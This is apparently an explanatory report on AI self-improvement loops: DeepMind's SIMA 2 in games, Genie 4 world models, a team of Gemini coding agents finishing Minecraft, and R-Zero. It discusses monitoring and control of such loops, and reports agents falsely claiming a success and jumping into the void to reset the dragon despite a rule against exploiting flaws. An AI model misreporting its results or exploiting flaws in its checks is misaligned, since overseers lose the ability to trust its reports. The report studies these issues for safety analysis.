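The 2026 version makes an exemption more likely. It describes frontier models as having general abilities close to or above those of Google's other models, which fits Gemini Pro better than a small model trained for games. A new capability now requires a full assessment only if it could undermine DeepMind's reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable, and better performance in Valheim is unlikely to do that. The company may also skip the assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, which SIMA 2's preview resembles, if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

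The Gemini models that set the tasks and scored the attempts are more likely to fall under the framework. People had done this work for SIMA 2's earlier training, so the loop automated a small part of AI research, though far less than the work of a whole team. But under the framework, any acceleration is expected to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", and the loop is a modest example of this. If similar loops began to train Google's most capable models and progress sped up substantially, the acceleration threshold could apply.

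The thresholds are based on how much a model contributes to AI research, whether or not it trains on its own experience. A coding assistant could therefore reach them without ever learning from its own work, and a game agent that practised for years could remain far below them. This is sensible for a policy about severe harm, but it gives DeepMind little reason to examine a loop like SIMA 2's under the framework while the agent's abilities remain harmless. Google has other safety practices for less severe risks, and the Responsible Development and Innovation Team's work on SIMA 2 probably falls under those.

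Google DeepMind publishes much more about its leading models. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company reports that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but finds no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. The report also covers testing by outside organisations and an assessment of whether the model cheats or exploits faults in its instructions. A similar assessment of cheating and exploitation would have been useful for an agent that trained on an automated judge's scores.

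A month later, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said people would keep oversight of the process. The interview and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict. AI may do a large share of the work while overall progress continues at about its earlier rate, for example because each advance takes more effort than the last. Whether the two statements are consistent depends largely on how DeepMind measures the historical rate and how large an increase it counts as "substantial".

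### Why open-ended learning worries safety researchers

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. Researchers build open-ended systems to get results that nobody planned, but unplanned results are hard to check in advance. Tight restrictions make a system more predictable but may also prevent the results it was built to produce.

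The ASKA experiments show the same tension. The fixed list of tasks was easy to inspect, but once the agent had mastered it, there was nothing new to do. The task setter could keep producing new tasks, but this gave Gemini control over the details. A system that also chose its own games and worlds would be even more open-ended, and its developers would know even less about what it would practise.

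Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended systems are hard to keep predictable, controllable and in line with human goals because they keep changing and build on their own output. A safety test run before release can therefore go out of date. If a team tests the tenth generation of an agent and the loop continues to the fiftieth, the results may no longer apply to the agent in use. The practical answer is to repeat the tests as the agent learns, which takes more work the longer the loop runs.

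DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses systems more capable than SIMA 2 and considers the possibility that AI could speed up AI research in a self-reinforcing cycle. It proposes two lines of defence to keep systems in line with human intentions. The first is to train the model well, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they could not reliably assess alone. The second is to limit the damage a badly trained model can do, through monitoring and restricted access.

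In ASKA, SIMA 2's loop trained the agent directly on Gemini's scores. Amplified oversight instead uses an AI to support a human decision, for instance by pointing out the moment in a video when the agent opened the wrong menu. Human checks would have been feasible in ASKA, since almost anyone can see whether a campfire is still burning. They will become harder if later agents work on projects that last for weeks or use strategies that people do not understand.

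### The case for studying such loops in games

The best defence of DeepMind's approach is that the agent's mistakes could do very little harm. The SIMA team wrote in 2024 that if the agent crashes a spaceship, "we can just restart the game". For SIMA 1, the team ran the commercial games in a secure cloud environment and concentrated on single-player tasks, so the agent's mistakes did not affect other players. Strictly supervising every practice attempt would have taken a lot of time and prevented almost no harm.

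Games also let researchers find the typical faults of self-improving agents where those faults do little harm. A robot that learns to satisfy a faulty judge might break equipment or hurt someone, whereas a game agent that does the same wastes some computing time.

I find this argument persuasive for the ASKA and Genie 3 experiments themselves.

A closed game contains the agent's actions but not the skills and training methods that come out of it, so it is a weaker guide to what comes next. DeepMind presents SIMA 2 as a step towards robots and plans to use agents' experience to train their successors. The agent uses a keyboard and mouse, which also operate ordinary computers. A habit that was harmless in ASKA could matter in a robot, a successor agent or an agent operating a computer.

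The low stakes also make games a good place to test oversight. Researchers could give the judge a fault, such as accepting the wrong building, and measure how many rounds of training pass before a human reviewer notices. They could add forbidden instructions to the task setter's output to see whether a filter catches them, or interrupt the agent after each generation to check that it still stops when told. If a safeguard failed, they would only have to restart, and they would learn which safeguards to trust before using the same kind of loop on a robot.

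## 2026: Genie 4 and agents that write their own programs

As of December 2026, DeepMind seems not to have published a successor to SIMA 2 or further results from the self-improvement loop. In early November, its website still presented SIMA 2 as the current SIMA agent. Two related projects moved forward in October. The first, Genie 4, is a new world model that generates longer-lasting scenes in which agents like SIMA might train. In the second, a team of Gemini 4 agents finished Minecraft by writing programs, and kept what they learned in notes and code instead of training on it.

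### A steadier world for a few minutes

DeepMind released Genie 4 to trusted testers on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later, subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, also got access (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. This is the most useful change for an agent, because one that leaves a hut for ninety seconds now has a better chance of finding the same hut when it returns. Collisions, flowing water and human movement are also more realistic, partly because Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, a Google model that generates video. Genie 4 also produces sound, including characters who talk to the user and to each other, but this would not help the published version of SIMA 2, which receives only pictures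 and text.

A session still lasts only a few minutes. Hadsell and colleagues warn that details and objects can drift, and that this gets more noticeable as a session goes on, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene. SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 mostly involved moving around to find things, so drift would affect this kind of task. Suppose the agent has to reach a red mushroom, looks away to get past a log, and finds a brown one when it looks back. If it walks to the brown mushroom, the judge may fail the attempt even though the agent did everything right.

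DeepMind names SIMA as a possible future user of Genie 4, whose worlds could be used to teach such agents new skills. It has not reported any experiment in which SIMA acted or trained in them. The company also repeats its view that exploring unlimited realistic environments is a key step towards AGI. A TechRadar columnist objected in *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* that a convincing fake world doesn't show that AI understands the real one. Training an agent depends on something narrower, whether actions in the generated world have the right consequences, and DeepMind has published no measurement of that for Genie 4.

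### Gemini as director

Genie 3 already let users type in events such as rain. Genie 4 adds a Gemini model that directs longer sequences. If a user asks for a robot arm to drip liquid into a laboratory plate and set off tiny sparks, the two models could work roughly as follows:

1. Gemini divides the request into steps, such as lowering the pipette, releasing the liquid and producing the sparks.
2. Genie 4 generates the scene while Gemini watches it.
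3. Gemini checks whether each step has happened before moving on, as 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026) describes.
4. If the user intervenes, for example by moving the plate, Gemini changes the remaining steps.

DeepMind has tried the same idea in robotics. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model at the time, wrote a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while generating the scene. DeepMind presents this as a source of endless robot simulations, but reports no success rate and no transfer to a physical robot.

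The captions create a problem for testing or training agents in such scenes. They give the world model the goal, which was not done in the 2025 tests with SIMA, so the model may show the robot picking up a cup regardless of the controls. Such a video could still teach a robot's planner what the steps of a task look like, but it would be poor evidence that a robot could carry them out.

A safer design would let Gemini, as director, control only the surroundings, for instance by sending a pedestrian across the agent's path, and give Genie 4 no information about the agent's goal. The judge would still need to be separate from the director, because a model that has steered a scene towards an outcome is a poor judge of whether the agent achieved it.

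### Four coding agents against the Ender Dragon

The Minecraft project did not use generated worlds. Killing the Ender Dragon is the closest thing the game has to an ending, and Scientific American reported that Clune had called it an even bigger target for AI than collecting diamonds. A player has to gather materials, make tools, build a portal to a fiery dimension called the Nether, and collect two rare ingredients there to make Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead the player to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon until the player destroys them.

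In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of the same general-purpose coding agent into a randomly generated world. The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which told them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode and to decide among themselves how to share the work. They received no strategy, list of subtasks or ready-made skills.

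Each agent controlled its player through Mineflayer, an open-source programming library for Minecraft bots. It wrote a short JavaScript program, for example to walk to a given place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and ran it in the game. The agent then received text listing the player's position, health and inventory, along with any error, and wrote its next program. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. A player had a program running about 40 percent of the time and otherwise stood idle while its agent read results and wrote code.

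The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 2,783 programs:

| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of labour in the game's chat |
| 1 h 42 min | The portal to the Nether opens |
| About 5.5 h | The team has 15 ender pearls, one of the two ingredients |
| 10 h 46 min | An agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End opens |
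| About 21 h | An agent works out that the crystals are healing the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The search for the stronghold shows what programming adds. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so human players usually follow it and throw again. The agent playing as "janesick" threw two eyes from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the starting points and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the directions of flight, the crossing point satisfies

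$$P_1 + t_1u_1 = P_2 + t_2u_2,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the distances along each line. The result was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

The fight went much less smoothly. It took nearly 14 hours, about half the run, and the dragon killed players 69 times. For most of that time the agents had not destroyed the crystals, which kept restoring the dragon to full health. "auratian" then worked out that a player could stack dirt beside a pillar, climb it, and break the crystal by hand. The team destroyed all ten in under five hours and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

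The players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. The difficulty was set to Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill. About 22 percent of the programs ended in an error. These failure rates would be far too high for an agent managing a company's servers, but they matter less in Minecraft, where a dead player returns to its bed and can often recover its belongings.

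Faldor and colleagues mention that people take a median of 45 hours to finish the game's main story, and that the speedrun record for a random world is under seven minutes. Neither figure is a fair comparison, because the run's four players played for 27 hours each, about 109 hours in total, and human players have to find their way by looking at the screen. The run cost about $520 up to the win at the model's introductory prices.

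It was also a single run, the first the researchers launched, so it shows that such a team can finish the game but not how often it would.

### Lessons in notes and code

The agents improved during the run without any training of the underlying model. Nineteen minutes in, one of them found a quirk in how Mineflayer handles crafting and warned the others. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. Code that stopped leftovers of an old program from interfering with a new one appeared in 1,519. The team also wrote down rules for the End, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive.

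Voyager stored skills as programs in 2023, but its designers built the skill library and the procedure for choosing tasks. The Gemini agents had general instructions to build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory, but they chose which tools to build and which lessons to record.

SIMA 2's loop stores what it learns in a very different place:

| | SIMA 2's loop | The Minecraft team |
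|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of the agent's network | Notes and program code |
| When a lesson can help | After the next round of training | As soon as another agent reads it |
| Can people read it? | Not directly | Yes |
| Can people remove one lesson? | Only with difficulty | Yes, by deleting the note or function |
| Where it helps | Perhaps in similar games and scenes | Mainly in Minecraft, through Mineflayer |

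Written lessons are much easier to oversee than lessons learned through training. A reviewer can find and delete the sentence "any barrel counts as a rain collector" in a shared file, but if training teaches an agent to walk to the wrong kind of building, people have to discover the habit from its behaviour. Written lessons also don't affect the model's other abilities, whereas SIMA 2 lost some of its skill in mathematics and science when it was trained on games.

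But an agent cannot learn everything from notes. "Approach the dragon only while it is perched" is easy to write down and useful straight away, but the fine mouse movements needed to hit a moving deer are hard to put into words, and an agent that plays by sight probably needs practice and training to learn them. The agent also has to find the right note at the right time, and a false note can mislead the whole team at once.

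One program falsely reported a success, and its author retracted the message two minutes later. In another case, an agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions of blaze powder, then reported one second later that it was bringing them back. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

How much the notes contributed is unknown. The researchers could start two new teams in a new world, give only one of them the first team's notes, and compare how long each takes. If the teams with notes were much faster over several pairs of runs, that would show that the agents had accumulated knowledge that carries over to new worlds. If later teams also became better at discovering and recording useful lessons, that would be closer to recursive self-improvement than anything reported from the SIMA loop.

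### What people could check

Researchers could follow the Minecraft run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time, but they never needed to. A fifth Gemini agent, the Observer, didn't play. It compared the players' claims with the game's records and looked for cheating. The world ran in a sandbox, and the programs could control only the agent's own character and couldn't start other processes or write files.

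The published accounts of SIMA 2's practice in ASKA describe nothing comparable. The evidence of success is also stronger than a score from a model judging a video, because the game's server recorded the dragon's defeat and the researchers kept a record of every program, chat message and death.

The monitoring also had weaknesses. The Observer ran on the same model as the players, so it might share their blind spots, and people reviewed only a sample of the logs. The agents had a web search tool too. Faldor and colleagues found no web request in the programs and no mention of a web source in the chat, but they do not report checking the search tool's records. Any undetected searches would hardly affect the main result, since Gemini had already learned a lot about Minecraft in training.

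The instructions were ambiguous about one tactic. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes, so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the dragon. The agents were allowed to use any means within the rules of survival mode, but were also told not to exploit flaws in the environment. Neither the Observer nor the human reviewers counted the reset as cheating. A stricter reviewer might have disagreed, and a live dashboard would have let that person stop the run to settle the matter.

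### Programs or pixels

Playing through a programming library is much easier than playing by sight, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. Mineflayer gives an agent the exact position of nearby blocks and creatures, including ore hidden behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state. A plugin finds routes around obstacles. SIMA 2, by contrast, has to recognise iron ore on the screen, turn towards it, walk there without falling into a hole and hold the mouse button long enough to mine it.

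The library also ties the agents to Minecraft. They would need a similar library to play ASKA, and they could not play in a Genie world because it has no game state. SIMA 2 can act in all three because it uses keyboard and mouse controls.

Two other projects had reported dragon kills shortly before. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planner with a model that selected actions. It played in a world chosen in advance for speedruns, on Peaceful difficulty, where most monsters do not appear. DeepMind's run was therefore a first only for play in a random world with no game-specific tools beyond the standard library.

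SIMA 2's closest rivals among agents that play by sight came from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other data. *Lumine* (2025) describes one trained on the role-playing game Genshin Impact.

| Agent | How it acts | How it learned | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Keyboard and mouse, from the screen | Human play and reinforcement learning in ten environments | Completed 26 of 50 types of task in Minecraft, a held-out game |
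| Game-TARS | Keyboard and mouse, from the screen | Very large-scale training on games and computer use | About twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks |
| Lumine | Keyboard and mouse, from the screen | Training on Genshin Impact | Finished a five-hour storyline |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Its own programs | General training, then notes and code | Killed the Ender Dragon in 27 h 14 min |
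| Claude Opus 5 agent | 37 ready-made tools | General training | Killed the Ender Dragon on Normal difficulty |

The results in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the agents. Lumine's five hours show that an agent can play from screen images for far longer than the short tasks on which DeepMind measured SIMA 2, although Genshin Impact helped by marking the next goal of its storyline on the screen. The Minecraft agents did not have to interpret images, but they had to work out a day of dependent steps for themselves.

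### Training the task setter as well

In both projects from October, as in the SIMA loop, the model that guides the work stays the same. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with language models by training two copies of one model together, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers them.

The solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it, the challenger's reward is essentially

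$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The challenger earns the full reward of 1 for a problem on which the solver agrees with itself half the time, and 0.2 for one on which it agrees 90 percent of the time. The challenger therefore learns to write problems at the edge of what the solver can do, whereas SIMA 2's task setter relied on its prompt for this skill. The method raised a small model's average score on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points.

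Over three rounds, however, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent as the problems got harder, and each new solver trained on the wrong answers along with the right ones. A SIMA loop with a trained task setter would face a similar danger, because the setter would learn to propose tasks that the agent often fails, where the judge's errors do the most damage. Training the judge on the agent's attempts could help if people supplied some of the verdicts. If the judge learned only from its own scores, it could become more confident in its mistakes.

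### Google's account of its own progress

In the same months, Google's leaders began to describe self-improvement on a much larger scale. On 16 October, 凤凰网科技's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), relaying a Business Insider story, reported that co-founder Sergey Brin had said models were now working with researchers to build the next version. Brin said Google was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement. As a sign of the change, Vihan Jain, who leads that work for Gemini, said post-training staff had begun asking for more use of Argon instead of more chips.

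The company's figures from that month were more modest, consistent with the Google safety report's conclusion that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

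The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also covers Kavukcuoglu's November remarks crediting recursive self-improvement for recent gains. It explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This meaning is broader than a system improving itself alone, and it doesn't specify how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scientists.

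Models that write and debug training code can change the training procedure itself, which SIMA 2 could not do in ASKA. Their work therefore fits the definition of recursive self-improvement better, even though people are involved throughout. The Minecraft agents are closer to this work than SIMA 2 is, because they used the same coding agent and tools that Google uses for software.

People also seem to check that work more closely than they checked SIMA 2's practice. Google states in the safety report, as quoted by 凤凰网科技, that a person must still review code changes before submission. When SIMA 2 practiced in ASKA, an attempt could enter its training data on Gemini's score alone.
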